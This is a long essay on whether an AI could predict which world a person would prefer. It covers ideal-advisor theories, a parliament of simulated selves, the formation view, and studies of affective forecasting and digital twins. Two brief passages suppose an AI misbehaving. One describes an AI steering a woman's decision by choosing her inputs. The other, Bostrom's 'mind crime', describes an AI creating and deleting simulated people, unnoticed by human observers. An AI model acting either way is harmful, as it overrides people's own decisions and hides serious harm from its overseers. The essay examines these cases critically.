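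Sobel also raises the possibility that the advisor would think the nurse better off dead. After living with far greater powers, the advisor might see an ordinary human life as people see their own after a severe brain injury. She would be reacting to her own loss, and the nurse's life might still be perfectly good for the nurse. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general worry that the limits removed from the ideal advisor do much to shape how people value things. For example, a villager may love her valley partly because she has one short life and no other valley.

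### A view from above all the lives

People often suppose they could choose well if they knew enough about all their possible lives at once. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes this as the ideal of a bird's-eye view, from which one person could take in every point of view she would have in those lives. She objects, as Campbell reports it, that nobody may be able to occupy such a standpoint. A person's traits affect how she remembers things, so an advisor too obtuse to appreciate other people's outlooks might live many lives and still misjudge them afterward. An advisor also can't fully appreciate, at one moment, both a philanthropist's pleasure in relieving suffering and a sadist's pleasure in causing it. An advisor with no particular traits would avoid these distortions, but it is doubtful that she would still be a person or have any basis for choosing.

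Rosati also asks why anyone should listen to this advisor. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, reports her view that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. The nurse could reasonably ignore advice from someone who shared her name and childhood but cared about nothing she recognised. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds to Rosati's complaint that full-information theories identify a person with her present motives, even though these may conflict with her ideals about the kind of person to be. He replies that those ideals are among her motives. If so, the nurse's wish to remain someone who looks after the sick would shape the advice, and the advisor would seem less of a stranger.

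Learning so much could also change the judge. According to Campbell, Loeb objects that repeating an experience many times can leave an advisor bored, bitter or indifferent. Loeb's own examples of poison and lifeguards involve a different kind of change. Learning that a drink is poisoned shows a man that it will not give him what he wanted all along. Three hundred years of leisure might instead make the nurse stop caring whether anyone needs her. She would know more by the end, but it is hard to say whether she had discovered that being needed was unimportant or had merely lost the capacity to care about it.

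How the nurse gets the information may also matter. Campbell quotes the philosopher J. David Velleman, who points out that a person would need a very different mind to know everything. Several different changes to her mind might work, and they could produce advisors with different desires. Before an AI could say what the nurse would want if she knew everything, it would have to decide which of those changes to make.

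### Several advisors with equal claims

Even if every advisor is sane, well informed and free of mistakes, the nurse may have several who give different advice. She wants to be useful, to stay close to her children and never to grow frail. One advisor plans her life around usefulness, another gives up usefulness for centuries of family life, and a third accepts old age in order to have both. All three plans are consistent, so she can't choose between them on that basis. Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe a similar difficulty over time. The nurse's outlook at thirty differs from her outlook at fifty, each would give rise to its own advisor, and picking the one from a particular day would be arbitrary.

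The AI could prefer the advisor most like the nurse as she is now. The appeal is that she would recognise the advice as her own. But people consult an advisor because their present outlook may be mistaken, so closeness to that outlook is an odd way to choose between advisors. It's also unclear how to measure closeness. An advisor who keeps ten of the nurse's minor tastes could be less like her than one who keeps only her love for her children.

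Another solution is for the nurse to choose. The AI would describe the well-informed women whose advice she could follow, and she would decide which of them to trust. Some people already do something like this when they turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the sort of person who succeeds in it. The nurse would still be poorly informed when she chose, but she would be choosing only among advisors who had already avoided plain mistakes, so this method is better than asking her what she wants. The AI could claim to know what each advisor would say, but which advice she ought to follow would depend partly on a choice she had yet to make.

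### An advisor who can be wrong

Most of these objections rule out only an advisor that must never be wrong, and nothing could meet that standard. Suppose a life goes well forever unless a certain computer program stops, in which case the life ends in disaster. No general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so no advisor that works by calculation could rank all such lives, however intelligent it was. Its advice about ordinary lives could still be useful.

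An advisor could also leave some lives unranked, just as a reasonable definition of baldness can leave some heads undecided. If some of the nurse's informed selves prefer Ward and others prefer Leisure, perhaps neither is better for her. An AI could tell her this and still say that both are better than a life of constant hunger. But people can reject constant hunger without an AI. The AI's knowledge would be most useful for attractive worlds with hidden faults, such as if it could foresee that she would be lonely after twenty years of leisure.

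Campbell has a more ambitious reply. He lowers the question from what the advisor would want to how satisfying each life feels from the inside. His advisor enters each life with no memory of the others, as if in a dream, and recalls all of them accurately afterwards. She then compares the lives in pairs, as often as she likes. A life gets two points for each win, one for a tie and none for a loss. Suppose she can't tell Ward from Leisure, or Leisure from Village, but finds Ward clearly more satisfying than Village. The scores are then:

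- Ward: 1 + 2 = 3
- Leisure: 1 + 1 = 2
- Village: 0 + 1 = 1

The scores give a rough order even though she could not tell neighbouring lives apart. Campbell expects different advisors to agree, because they would be reporting how each life felt rather than choosing what to value. He thinks even a laboratory rat might manage such a comparison by pressing levers. He answers Rosati's point about appreciating incompatible lives at the same moment by arguing that people compare chocolate and strawberry ice cream all the time, though nobody can taste them separately at the same moment.

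If he is right, an AI could in principle learn which world would feel best to the nurse, but it could learn this without knowing which world she would endorse. Campbell says the most satisfying life someone could have might be that of a serial killer, and he hopes most people would not want that life even if they knew this for certain. His advisor reaches agreement because she leaves out the question of what to value, but the test-run argument depends on an answer to that question.

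In a 2006 dissertation, Anton Tupa denies that the advisor has to live the lives. He thinks she could assess them using facts about them, since he doubts that knowing what something is like tells her anything important about its value. Dougherty and colleagues similarly argue that someone can have good evidence about an experience without knowing what it is like. If Tupa is right, both of Sobel's models are unnecessary, and the AI could form its judgement without taking on anybody's point of view. That seems plausible for fairness or early death, but less so for centuries of leisure, because their value to the nurse depends so much on how they would feel and on what she would come to care about.

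### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest replacing the single judge with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of the nurse, starting from different ages and developing in different ways. Some of these versions would get seats in the parliament, where they would vote and make trades. None of them would have to live several lives and forget them, so Sobel's worries about amnesia would not arise. Disagreement among them would also matter less, because the parliament has a procedure for reaching a joint decision.

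But voting does not always produce one. Suppose the nurse, the person used to leisure and the villager have one seat each and vote according to the rankings above. Ward beats Leisure, Leisure beats Village, and Village beats Ward, each by two votes to one. Whichever life the parliament chooses, a majority would prefer another. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second produces a tie, with three points for each life.

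Trades might break the tie. The villager might give up her first choice to avoid Leisure if she cares very little about anything else. But the AI would then have to compare how strongly the three women feel, and there is no agreed scale for that, even when all three are versions of one person. The result also depends on how seats are allocated. If the person used to leisure gets three seats and the others keep one each, Leisure beats Ward by three votes to two and Village by four to one. Muehlhauser and crazy88 recognise this kind of danger, noting that if most of the lives a person could lead would drive her insane, insane versions of her would control a randomly chosen parliament.

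They also admit that no member would have lived every life, so members could misjudge the lives they had not tried. They think Sobel's worry about an advisor who finds ordinary humans better off dead may still apply, since a parliament of greatly improved selves could share that prejudice.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 do not regard these faults as decisive, because they treat CEV as a way of finding out what is good for a person, not as a definition of it. A definition based on what a person's ideal advisor would say requires the advisor to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, while a method only has to be accurate enough to lead to what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live". A parliament might meet this standard by avoiding the worst worlds and finding one of many good ones. Muehlhauser and crazy88 say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they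 knew how their parliaments had voted.

That modest claim is probably true, but it is harder to say what the method approximates. Supporters of CEV compare it with chess, where a program can look for good moves even though it could never calculate the whole game. This works because the rules define checkmate exactly. An AI predicting the nurse's verdict has a comparable target if every sensible way of informing her would lead her to the same answer. But if one sensible way leads her to Ward and another to Leisure, the AI could predict both answers perfectly and still not know which world to make.

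## The case that the preference is formed only by living and reflecting

The test-run argument and the simpler view both assume that people can discover which world they prefer, either by living in a world or by asking an AI. According to a third position, the formation view, there is no preference to discover until the person has formed one through a process of reflection, which may take decades and look much like an ordinary life. If so, to know the result early, an AI would have to predict a process that has barely begun.

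### Present wants and the finished preference

The nurse can say today that she wants more sleep and no frail old age. A preference between worlds, meaning a utility function, covers much more, because it has to compare any two worlds, including ones with customs nobody has thought of. If someone pressed her to rank two strange worlds, she could answer, but she would probably add that she would like time to think and that a more considered judgement should count for more. Supporters of the formation view conclude that her present answer is not her preference, because she endorses an unfinished process that could overturn it.

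The nurse's deference shows that she distrusts her present judgement, but it does not by itself show that she has no preference yet. A man who trusts a blood pressure monitor more than his own guess also defers to a later result, even though he already has a blood pressure. Supporters also need to claim that reflection forms the nurse's preference instead of revealing one she already has.

Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* gives that claim some support. As thiagovscoelho (2023) summarises it, aspiration is agency directed at acquiring values. Someone who starts going to concerts because she suspects she is missing something does not love the music yet, and nobody could find that love by examining her mind. Still, a friend with the same tastes might correctly predict that she will come to love it. The formation view therefore does not by itself rule out predicting a value before someone holds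 it.

The view also fits some people better than others, because it describes those who are willing to let their wants change. A doctor who has devoted her life to ending malaria might regard a future in which she stopped caring about it as a defeat, no matter how carefully she had reflected along the way.

### Authority over the process

Supporters also think that people should decide for themselves how to reflect. If the process the nurse would choose for herself would lead her to reject a world, nobody could legitimately announce that she prefers it. Suppose she would want to spend some years in a convent and argue with her sister, without any advice from an AI. Even an accurate forecast of what she would conclude after a thousand hours of tuition by an AI would then predict the result of the wrong process.

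One reason to give her this authority is that she would probably enjoy life more. *What I Think, If Not Why* cites a known principle of hedonic psychology, the study of pleasure and happiness, that people are happier when they direct their own lives. But an AI could perhaps make her just as happy by letting her believe she was directing hers. The formation view therefore needs a stronger reason, which is that a conclusion somebody else chose for her would not be her own.

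The 2024 post *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* distinguishes predicting a decision from making it. A compiler turns a programmer's code into faster machine code, but the original code still determines what the machine does. Similarly, an AI might simulate the nurse better than her own brain cells do, but she would still be the one deciding. If the AI showed her a formal proof that she would approve of a world, she could deliberately disapprove, and the proof would be wrong.

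Commenters on the post objected that an AI could control her decision without making it. Someone who puts a kettle on a lit stove controls whether the water boils without steering individual molecules. Similarly, an AI that knew how she responds to every input could control her decision by choosing the inputs. The post's author answers that after manipulation that strong, she is no longer really present, so the result is not her decision. Another commenter asked whether a cult member is absent too, since he could still change his mind and leave. The reply leaves that question mostly open. Because people influence each other's decisions constantly, someone still has to specify how much influence is too much.

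An AI can still make a forecast. Someone who predicts the nurse's decision without interfering in her life takes no authority away from her.

### Simulated people

Supporters of the formation view doubt that even a superintelligent AI could find a useful shortcut. One argument is that a person's values may be about as complicated as her whole mind, so working out what she values would more or less mean simulating that mind. (A strict utilitarian, whose values can be stated in one sentence, might be an exception.) An accurate forecast of the nurse's verdict would then contain a simulated nurse who makes friends and lies awake at night, and who might matter morally as much as the original.

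Yudkowsky raised this problem in a 2008 post on what he called nonperson predicates. An AI that tries to predict people will look for accurate models of them, and the most accurate model of a person may itself be a person. If the AI tries millions of models and deletes the poor ones, it may be creating and killing people on an enormous scale. He suggested that the AI test each computation before running it. The test returns either "certainly not a person" or "don't know", and the AI runs only computations that get the first result. The test may return "don't know" for a harmless weather model, but it must never return "certainly not a person" for a computation that is a person.

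Such a test would be easier to write than a full theory of what makes someone a person, since it only has to recognise some of the safe cases. But those cases have to include models accurate enough to forecast the nurse's verdict. If there is no shortcut, the test would return "don't know" for every such model, and the AI could not run any of them.

Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls this kind of harm "mind crime". He imagines an AI that creates vast numbers of conscious simulated people to study human psychology and destroys them once it has learned what it needs, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. The victims exist only inside the computer, so people watching what the AI does in the outside world could miss the crime.

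Some invented figures suggest how large a simulated test run might be. If the nurse's verdict depends partly on chance, a single run shows only one way things could go. The AI might therefore want to know in what share of runs she approves. For a true share *p* and *n* independent runs, the standard error of the estimate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.015, so the usual 95 per cent margin is about three percentage points either way. A thousand runs of five years each contain 5,000 years of the nurse's life. She dislikes the world in about 400 of those runs, which together contain about 2,000 years of her life. If each run includes fifty people in equal detail, the AI has created 50,000 people to estimate one percentage.

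A simulated test run would thus move the harm from the people who requested the run to the people inside it. The nurse could agree beforehand to let the AI simulate her. Each simulated nurse would remember agreeing but might want to withdraw in the second year, and only someone outside could let her out. Stopping a run at the end might also amount to killing everyone in it, including those who liked it there.

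All this assumes that a computed person can have experiences, which many philosophers doubt. If she can't, the runs harm nobody. But nobody knows how to settle the question, and even a one in ten chance that computed people are conscious would make 400 unhappy runs as bad, in expectation, as 40 unhappy people. The same worry applies to the parliament of selves that Muehlhauser and crazy88 propose, since its members are simulated versions of one person.

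### Which parts of a life have a shortcut

Someone who wants the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 can add them one at a time or use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which gives 500,000,500,000 at once. Some calculations provably have no such formula, but that does not settle whether a human life is one of them, and some parts of a life may have a shortcut even if others do not.

Much of the nurse's life looks easy to predict. She will need company, get used to a better bed, and probably adore her first grandchild. These reactions hardly depend on what she lives through beforehand. Her husband can often finish her sentences without running a copy of her. An AI could presumably predict much more than he can, perhaps even the rough odds that a given world would suit her, using models far too crude to be people.

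The hard parts to forecast are those where small events lead to larger ones, such as which friend she quarrels with, or whether she hears an argument about religion in a good week or a bad one. Suppose an error in the forecast of her circumstances doubles every month. An error of one part in a million would grow to full size in about twenty months, because 2²⁰ is slightly over a million. Making the first measurement a thousand times more precise would add only about ten months, for a total of thirty, still well short of five years.

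This kind of sensitivity would defeat a detailed simulation too. The simulated nurse would start from slightly wrong measurements and soon be living a different life from the real one. A full run would show what someone very like the nurse might decide, and a thousand runs would show how often, but none would show what the nurse herself will decide. The no-shortcut premise therefore supports less than its defenders want. If small events determine her verdict, simulation gives only odds, and a cruder model might give nearly the same odds without creating anyone. If her verdict depends on stable traits, an AI might predict it from those.

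The premise is most plausible for the details of what she comes to value, since these may depend on long conversations that nobody can summarise without having them. It is least plausible for worlds she would reject after almost any course of living and reflecting, such as one that kept her in solitary confinement. For a choice between two attractive worlds, its plausibility is somewhere in between, and nobody has shown where.

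### Whether present wants already fix the process

Defenders of the simpler view reply that the nurse already wants her preferences to be free to develop, and that she may also object to an AI that creates suffering people to get the result sooner. An AI that does what she wants would respect both wishes. She already has wishes about how she should come to decide which world is best, even though her present wants don't determine the answer, so an AI could serve her on that basis from the first day.

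This answer brings the two sides close together, since both now want the AI to follow her wishes about the process. They still disagree about whether she has enough wishes of this kind. She may never have considered whether to reflect for ten years or three hundred, whether to take a drug that improved her memory, or whether to let very persuasive strangers near her.

She would need some idea of what matters to her before she could answer well. For example, she would keep the persuaders out if she prized independence, but might let them in if she prized truth. Supporters of the formation view concede that their account is circular here, because designing the process well requires some of the preference it is supposed to produce. They think a superintelligent AI might help her with this problem. But its help would also influence the preference she forms, and she would have to decide how much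 help to accept.

A rough way of reflecting might be enough to start with. The nurse could reflect for a year, use what she learned to improve her way of reflecting, and repeat the process, much as toolmakers have often used poor tools to make better ones. But a toolmaker can check each new straight edge against a standard of straightness that does not change, while the nurse would be judging each improvement by values that the previous round had altered.

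*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* gives another reason to doubt that an obliging AI would leave the process intact. It argues that research has focused on representing human values accurately and neglected how they change, and it calls for work aimed directly at preserving people's control over the world. The nurse might ask the AI what to cook, then how to settle a quarrel with her son, then what to think of the new world. She wants each answer when she asks for it, but after five years she might be badly out of practice at reflecting, though still free to do it. The defenders will say that the AI would hold back if she would object to this, but she wants both the convenience and the practice, and she may not have decided which she wants more.

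### Two orders of experience, two settled verdicts

Idealising subjectivism is related to both the formation view and the full-information theories of Brandt and Railton. It holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would desire or approve of it after some procedure had improved her, such as a long period of reflection and argument. As with the nurse's several advisors, different versions of the procedure might leave her with different attitudes. She can't use her improved attitudes to choose between the versions, because those attitudes would depend on which version she went through.

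A small model shows how this could happen without any mistake on her part. Let *w* be the weight the nurse gives to free time, from 0 to 1, and let 1 − *w* be the weight she gives to being needed. She starts at 0.5. She endorses a world without work or ageing if *w* settles above 0.5 and rejects it if *w* settles below. In one year she learns the cello, which raises *w* by 0.2. In another she looks after a friend who has had a bad accident, which lowers it by 0.2. After each year, habit strengthens whichever weight is larger, so *w* moves halfway to 1 if it is above 0.5 and halfway to 0 if it is below.

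| Order of experience | *w* after the first year | *w* after the second year | Where *w* settles | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cello, then friend | 0.85 | 0.825 | 1 | Endorses |
| Friend, then cello | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0 | Rejects |

When the cello comes first, *w* rises to 0.7 and habit raises it further to 0.85. The year with her friend then lowers it to 0.65, which is still above the middle, so habit raises it again. When the year with her friend comes first, *w* falls below the middle and habit lowers it further. The cello then raises it, but not past the middle, so habit lowers it again. Both nurses have had the same two experiences, and more years of the same habit only make each of them surer.

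The example also shows that a hypothesis in *What are we assuming about utility functions?* is ambiguous. The hypothesis is that a person's values would converge to some function V after enough reflection. This could mean that her values converge on every route, possibly to different functions, or that they converge to the same function on every route. Only the first is true in the example, but an AI would have a single target only if the second were true.

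She could try to resolve the conflict by learning about it. Suppose that after the second year each nurse reads the other's diary. If this moves each 0.2 towards the other, they reach 0.625 and 0.375, and neither has changed her verdict. If it moves each 0.4, they reach 0.425 and 0.575, and they have swapped verdicts. They agree only if one diary is much more persuasive than the other. That could well happen with real people, and it would be some evidence that one verdict was better founded. She could also check whether the result depended on which diary she read first.

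*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a sequel to the 2024 post on deciding, proposes considering all the life stories a person could have, under every possible influence. Events determine which story she lives, but they do not change the collection. The proposal excludes stories in which something rewrites her brain and includes some with no superintelligent AI or expert swindler. Her decisions across the remaining stories would be the standard for what counts as her own decision.

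In the cello example, the collection contains one endorsement and one rejection whichever year really comes first, so it is stable but does not determine which world to choose. The post mostly leaves it to the people in the stories to combine them, in the hope that they would all choose the same rule. Perhaps both nurses would accept a world in which people could work if they liked, and then the method would succeed. But if the second nurse thinks that optional work is only a hobby and that nobody is really needed when the need has been arranged, the two may not agree on any rule. The method also requires an AI to find out what happens in a huge number of lives. If there is no shortcut, the AI would have to simulate those lives, and avoiding route dependence this way would create far more simulated people than a single forecast would.

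### Reflecting in company

The nurse would hardly want to do all this alone. She would want to talk to her children and old colleagues, who would be forming their own preferences at the same time. Their friends would be involved too, and soon the process would include a whole society. Her authority over the process would then conflict with other people's. She might want her son to visit on Sundays and argue with her, while he might want to spend ten years in another country working out what he thinks without her.

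At this point, supporters of the formation view start to doubt that anybody's complete preference is worth defining. People would instead need to settle how to organise a society in which they can live and think well together. They could discuss that in much less detail than a ranking of all possible worlds would require, for instance by asking who may leave, who may persuade whom, and what nobody may do to a person who is still making up her mind. The nurse's five years in a new world would then be part of her reflection, and her verdict at the end would be another judgement she was free to revise.

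## How well people and AI systems predict reactions to an unfamiliar life

Nobody has studied how people judge whole worlds, but psychologists have compared people's predictions of how they would feel after a big change, called affective forecasts, with how other people who have been through it feel. More recently, computer scientists have tested how well AI systems predict a particular person's answers and choices.

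### Break-ups and tenure

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, surveyed 571 psychology students at the University of Texas at Austin. The students rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and those without a partner predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship. The researchers compared these forecasts with the ratings of students who had really had the experience, either recently (within two months for a break-up, six for a relationship) or longer ago:

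| Event | Forecasters' happiness now | Their forecast | Students with recent experience | Students with older experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up | 5.27 | 3.89 | 5.42 | 5.46 |
| New relationship | 5.17 | 5.79 | 5.91 | 5.71 |

The single students' forecasts were roughly right. Forecasts about break-ups were too pessimistic by about one and a half points, and students who had been through a break-up were no less happy than those who had not.

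The researchers compared the forecasters with other students whose relationships had already ended, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Some of those other students had presumably ended the relationship themselves and were glad of it. Gilbert and colleagues recognised this second problem and then studied tenure, a permanent university post, because hardly any assistant professor hopes to be denied it. Thirty-three assistant professors predicted how happy they would be with and without tenure, and 67 former assistant professors reported how happy they were.

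For the first five years after the decision, the forecasters expected an average of 5.90 with tenure and 3.42 without it. The reported averages were 5.24 and 4.71, a gap of 0.53 points rather than the predicted 2.48. Gilbert and colleagues urge caution because only seven of the people in this comparison had failed to get tenure.

The forecasts for years six to ten were much closer. The professors expected 5.65 with tenure and 4.97 without, against reported averages of 5.82 and 5.23. They knew the disappointment would fade but were mainly wrong about how soon. If people make the same mistake about new worlds, their forecasts will be worst for the first few years, the years a trial would cover.

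Gilbert and colleagues attribute the gloomy forecasts partly to what they call the psychological immune system, the many ways people make themselves feel better after bad news. It works best when people don't notice it, so they leave it out of their forecasts. Two of the other causes they list matter for unfamiliar worlds. People may picture the wrong event, since "going blind" can mean anything from a slow decline to an injury during a rescue. They also concentrate on the event and forget that the rest of their life will continue. A professor without tenure still has her friends, her garden and her children's school plays. In a world without work or ageing, much of that background would change too, so the nurse can't assume that she would mind less than she expects.

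The order of the questions may also explain some of the gap. The students rated their present happiness before the questionnaire mentioned romance, but they made their forecasts with a break-up in mind. A recently single student might have given a lower rating if she had been reminded of the break-up first. Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on what the forecast is for. If the student wants to know how her ordinary days will go, she is wrong to think mostly about the break-up. But someone judging a world does have that world in mind. The nurse might be cheerful on most days and still say, when asked about the new world as a whole, that she wishes it had never come.

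### Life on dialysis

People with serious illnesses often rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Either the healthy people were mistaken or the patients said their lives were better than they felt them to be.

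To find out which, the researchers matched 49 patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. Three times a week, the patients spent about three hours connected to a machine that cleaned their blood, and they had done so for an average of 3.3 years. For one week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, usually once in every ninety minutes, and asked about their mood just before the beep. Answers ranged from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

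| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The measured difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance, and the study was probably large enough to detect a difference of 0.23. The healthy people expected to be unhappy on balance, but the patients were mostly in a good mood. The patients also remembered their week accurately, which counts against the explanation that they were putting on a brave face.

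Some doubt remains, because people who have been ill for years may call a milder feeling "very pleasant" than healthy people would. Riis and colleagues think this unlikely, since the gap between patients and the public had also appeared on scales with more clearly defined steps. Only 35 per cent of eligible patients agreed to take part, but those who refused reported a similar mood on a questionnaire (0.74). Patients who had died or given up treatment could not answer, and a trial world might lose its unhappiest inhabitants in a similar way.

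The bottom row of the table casts some doubt on Mill's idea that people who have experienced both sides are the best judges. Dialysis patients have experienced illness, and most can presumably remember being well. Yet they thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, while the healthy people in the study averaged 0.83. To judge a new world after five years in it, someone would have to compare it with what her life in the old one would have been like by then, which she hasn't experienced and could get just as wrong.

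These findings don't mean that dialysis is as good as health. Riis and colleagues note that people also value meaning, achievement and identity, which may have little to do with mood. A patient in good spirits can still badly want a working kidney. The study therefore shows that healthy people are bad at predicting mood, which is only one part of how someone would judge life on dialysis. It leaves open how well they would predict the overall judgment. A healthy woman who says she would hate to depend on a machine may be wrong about her moods but still correctly predict what she would say about that life after five years.

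In 2009, Gilbert and other colleagues reported that people predicted how much they would enjoy an experience more accurately from a stranger's account than by imagining it. The dialysis figures are consistent with this, because a healthy participant who forecast the patients' own average would have been far closer than −0.38. This supports Dougherty and colleagues against Paul, at least where witnesses exist. Without witnesses, people would have to rely on their imagination, which did worse, or ask an AI.

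### How often people agree with themselves

No forecast can be reliably right about someone whose answer to the same question changes from day to day. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how often this happens with hard moral choices. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as their number of children, the years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session with the details rearranged.

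The researchers analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, these people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They did so least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when the features were more evenly balanced. By analogy, a person's verdict on a world with great attractions and great drawbacks might vary from week to week, though it should hardly vary for a world of famine.

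Researchers often adjust a model's accuracy for this unsteadiness. Participants answer the same questions twice, and the researchers divide the model's rate of agreement with a person by the person's rate of agreement with herself. If she repeats 80 per cent of her own answers and a model matches 68 per cent of them, the model's scaled accuracy is

68 / 80 = 85 per cent.

The scaled figure is fairer to the model, but 100 per cent on this scale isn't perfection. Suppose a woman has a usual answer to a yes-or-no question and gives it with probability *p* each time, independently. Two of her answers agree with probability

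*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If she gives her usual answer with probability *p* = 0.8, two of her answers will match with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 80 per cent of the time, so its scaled accuracy is 0.80/0.68, or about 118 per cent. An AI can therefore predict a person better than her own earlier answer does, if it has learned her usual answer and ignores the occasions when she answers differently.

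Keswani and colleagues found signs that off days were not the whole explanation, which makes this less encouraging for people who want to ask an AI. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and the models matched less closely the further apart the sessions were, though the effect was small. One kind of AI model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least steady participants than for the steadiest. For the least steady participants, models trained on an early session also usually became less accurate over time.

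Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the study continued. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone. The difference matters because a faithful adviser should follow the first kind of change and disregard the second. In a trial world, if the nurse approves in March and disapproves in April, an observer would likewise need to know her reasons to tell whether she has changed her mind or is just tired. The study also lasted only days and asked people who were not doctors about imaginary patients. Views about a whole way of life could change far more over five years.

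### Simulated respondents

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to predict individuals with a language model. An AI interviewer interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each on their childhood, families, work and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. The simulated people and the real ones both answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

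The simulations based on interviews matched about 69 per cent of participants' real answers. Participants who took the survey again two weeks later repeated about 81 per cent of theirs. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a scaled accuracy of 85 per cent. When the model had no interview and knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics, the scaled accuracy was 71 per cent.

In a later version of the study, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and based some simulations on each person's answers to other survey questions as well as the interview. With both sources combined, accuracy rose to 72.8 per cent against a repeat rate of 79.5 per cent, a scaled accuracy of about 92 per cent. Much of that accuracy requires no knowledge of the individual, since giving the most common answer to every question would match 59.3 per cent of the answers, a scaled accuracy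 of about 75 per cent.

It is more informative to ask how far the model gets from the common answer towards the person's own consistency:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 ≈ 67 per cent.

So the simulations covered about two thirds of the distance, and the model did learn something about these particular people. Each simulation agreed with its own participant 73 per cent of the time, but only 64 per cent of the time with a generic simulation that had no information about that person. Simulations built from demographic facts alone resembled the generic one more than the person.

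A more capable model improved accuracy only slightly. With interviews alone, accuracy was 68.9 per cent in the first version and 69.4 per cent in the later one, while adding the survey answers raised it by about three points. The comparison is rough because the repeat rates also differ, but it suggests that a lack of information about a person can limit an AI's predictions more than a lack of intelligence does. A superintelligent AI might have far more information than a two-hour interview provides, and might infer more from it.

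Some of the accuracy also comes from finding answers in the interviews. Park and colleagues removed duplicate questions, but they estimate that the answers to about one in ten survey items appear in the interviews and that about four in ten more can be inferred from them. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss. An AI could learn from the nurse's interview whether she has a boss, and perhaps how she feels about old age. But the interview couldn't include her reaction to her three-hundredth birthday, so the AI would have to infer that from much weaker evidence.

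The simulations were worse at predicting people's actions. Participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the group's average choice for everybody gave an average error of 0.28. The simulations built from both interviews and surveys had an error of 0.29, so knowing a person's life story did not help. Participants who played again two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21, so people were consistent enough for better individual predictions to be possible. The simulated players favoured the highest-earning choices too strongly. An AI with a record of what the nurse says about generosity or hard work may still be unable to predict what she would do in a world where neither requires any sacrifice.

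The simulations also misjudged how much small changes in circumstances affect people. Park and colleagues repeated five social science experiments in which some participants read one version of a story and others read another. The best-informed simulations usually got the direction of the effect right, and their effects tended to be larger in the experiments where the real effects were larger. But the simulated effects were typically about five times too large, partly because effect size is the difference between two groups divided by how much people vary, and the simulated people varied too little. Even so, an AI with this fault would make the nurse's reaction to a new world look more certain than it is. Simulated people also gave the same answer about 95 per cent of the time when asked the same question again, considerably more often than the real participants did.

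### Digital twins

Researchers now often call an AI model of one person, built from that person's data, a "digital twin". A common test bed is Twin-2K-500, a 2025 dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions on personality, reasoning, spending and other topics. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from these answers matched about 72 per cent of their originals' new answers. The figure rises to 88 per cent when scaled by how consistently people repeated their own answers, which implies that they repeated about 82 per cent. Park and colleagues got similar results with models built from life stories instead of long questionnaires.

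Such averages can hide a failure to tell people apart. Most people score near the middle on a personality trait, so a model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about everyone unusual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing, and looked separately at people with low, middling and high scores. In many cases the models gave nearly the same prediction for everyone. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

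The personality results of Park and colleagues show how easily this happens. Predicting the average for every participant gave an error of 0.65 on a five-point scale, and so did simulations that used demographic facts. Simulations that also used interviews and survey answers reduced the error to 0.47, compared with 0.30 when participants took the test twice. The richer information did make the predictions more individual, but an accuracy figure for the demographic simulations, reported alone, would have looked like evidence that they could tell participants apart. In predictions about a new world, the people misjudged would be those who differ from the majority, like Moss's exceptional patients. If 90 per cent of nurses would love a life of leisure, an AI that tells every nurse she would love it will be 90 per cent accurate but wrong about every nurse who would not.

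Twins' success in one area also hasn't shown that they succeed in another. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that learned which of a person's earlier answers bear on whether she would buy a product at a given price. The researchers then froze the system and tested it on 30 people and 20 products that were new to it. What it had learned carried over to them, but the paper expressly does not claim that the method would work for other kinds of question. Going from known products to new ones is a much smaller step than going from this world to one without jobs. Still, the design is good because it tests the system on unfamiliar people and unfamiliar products together.

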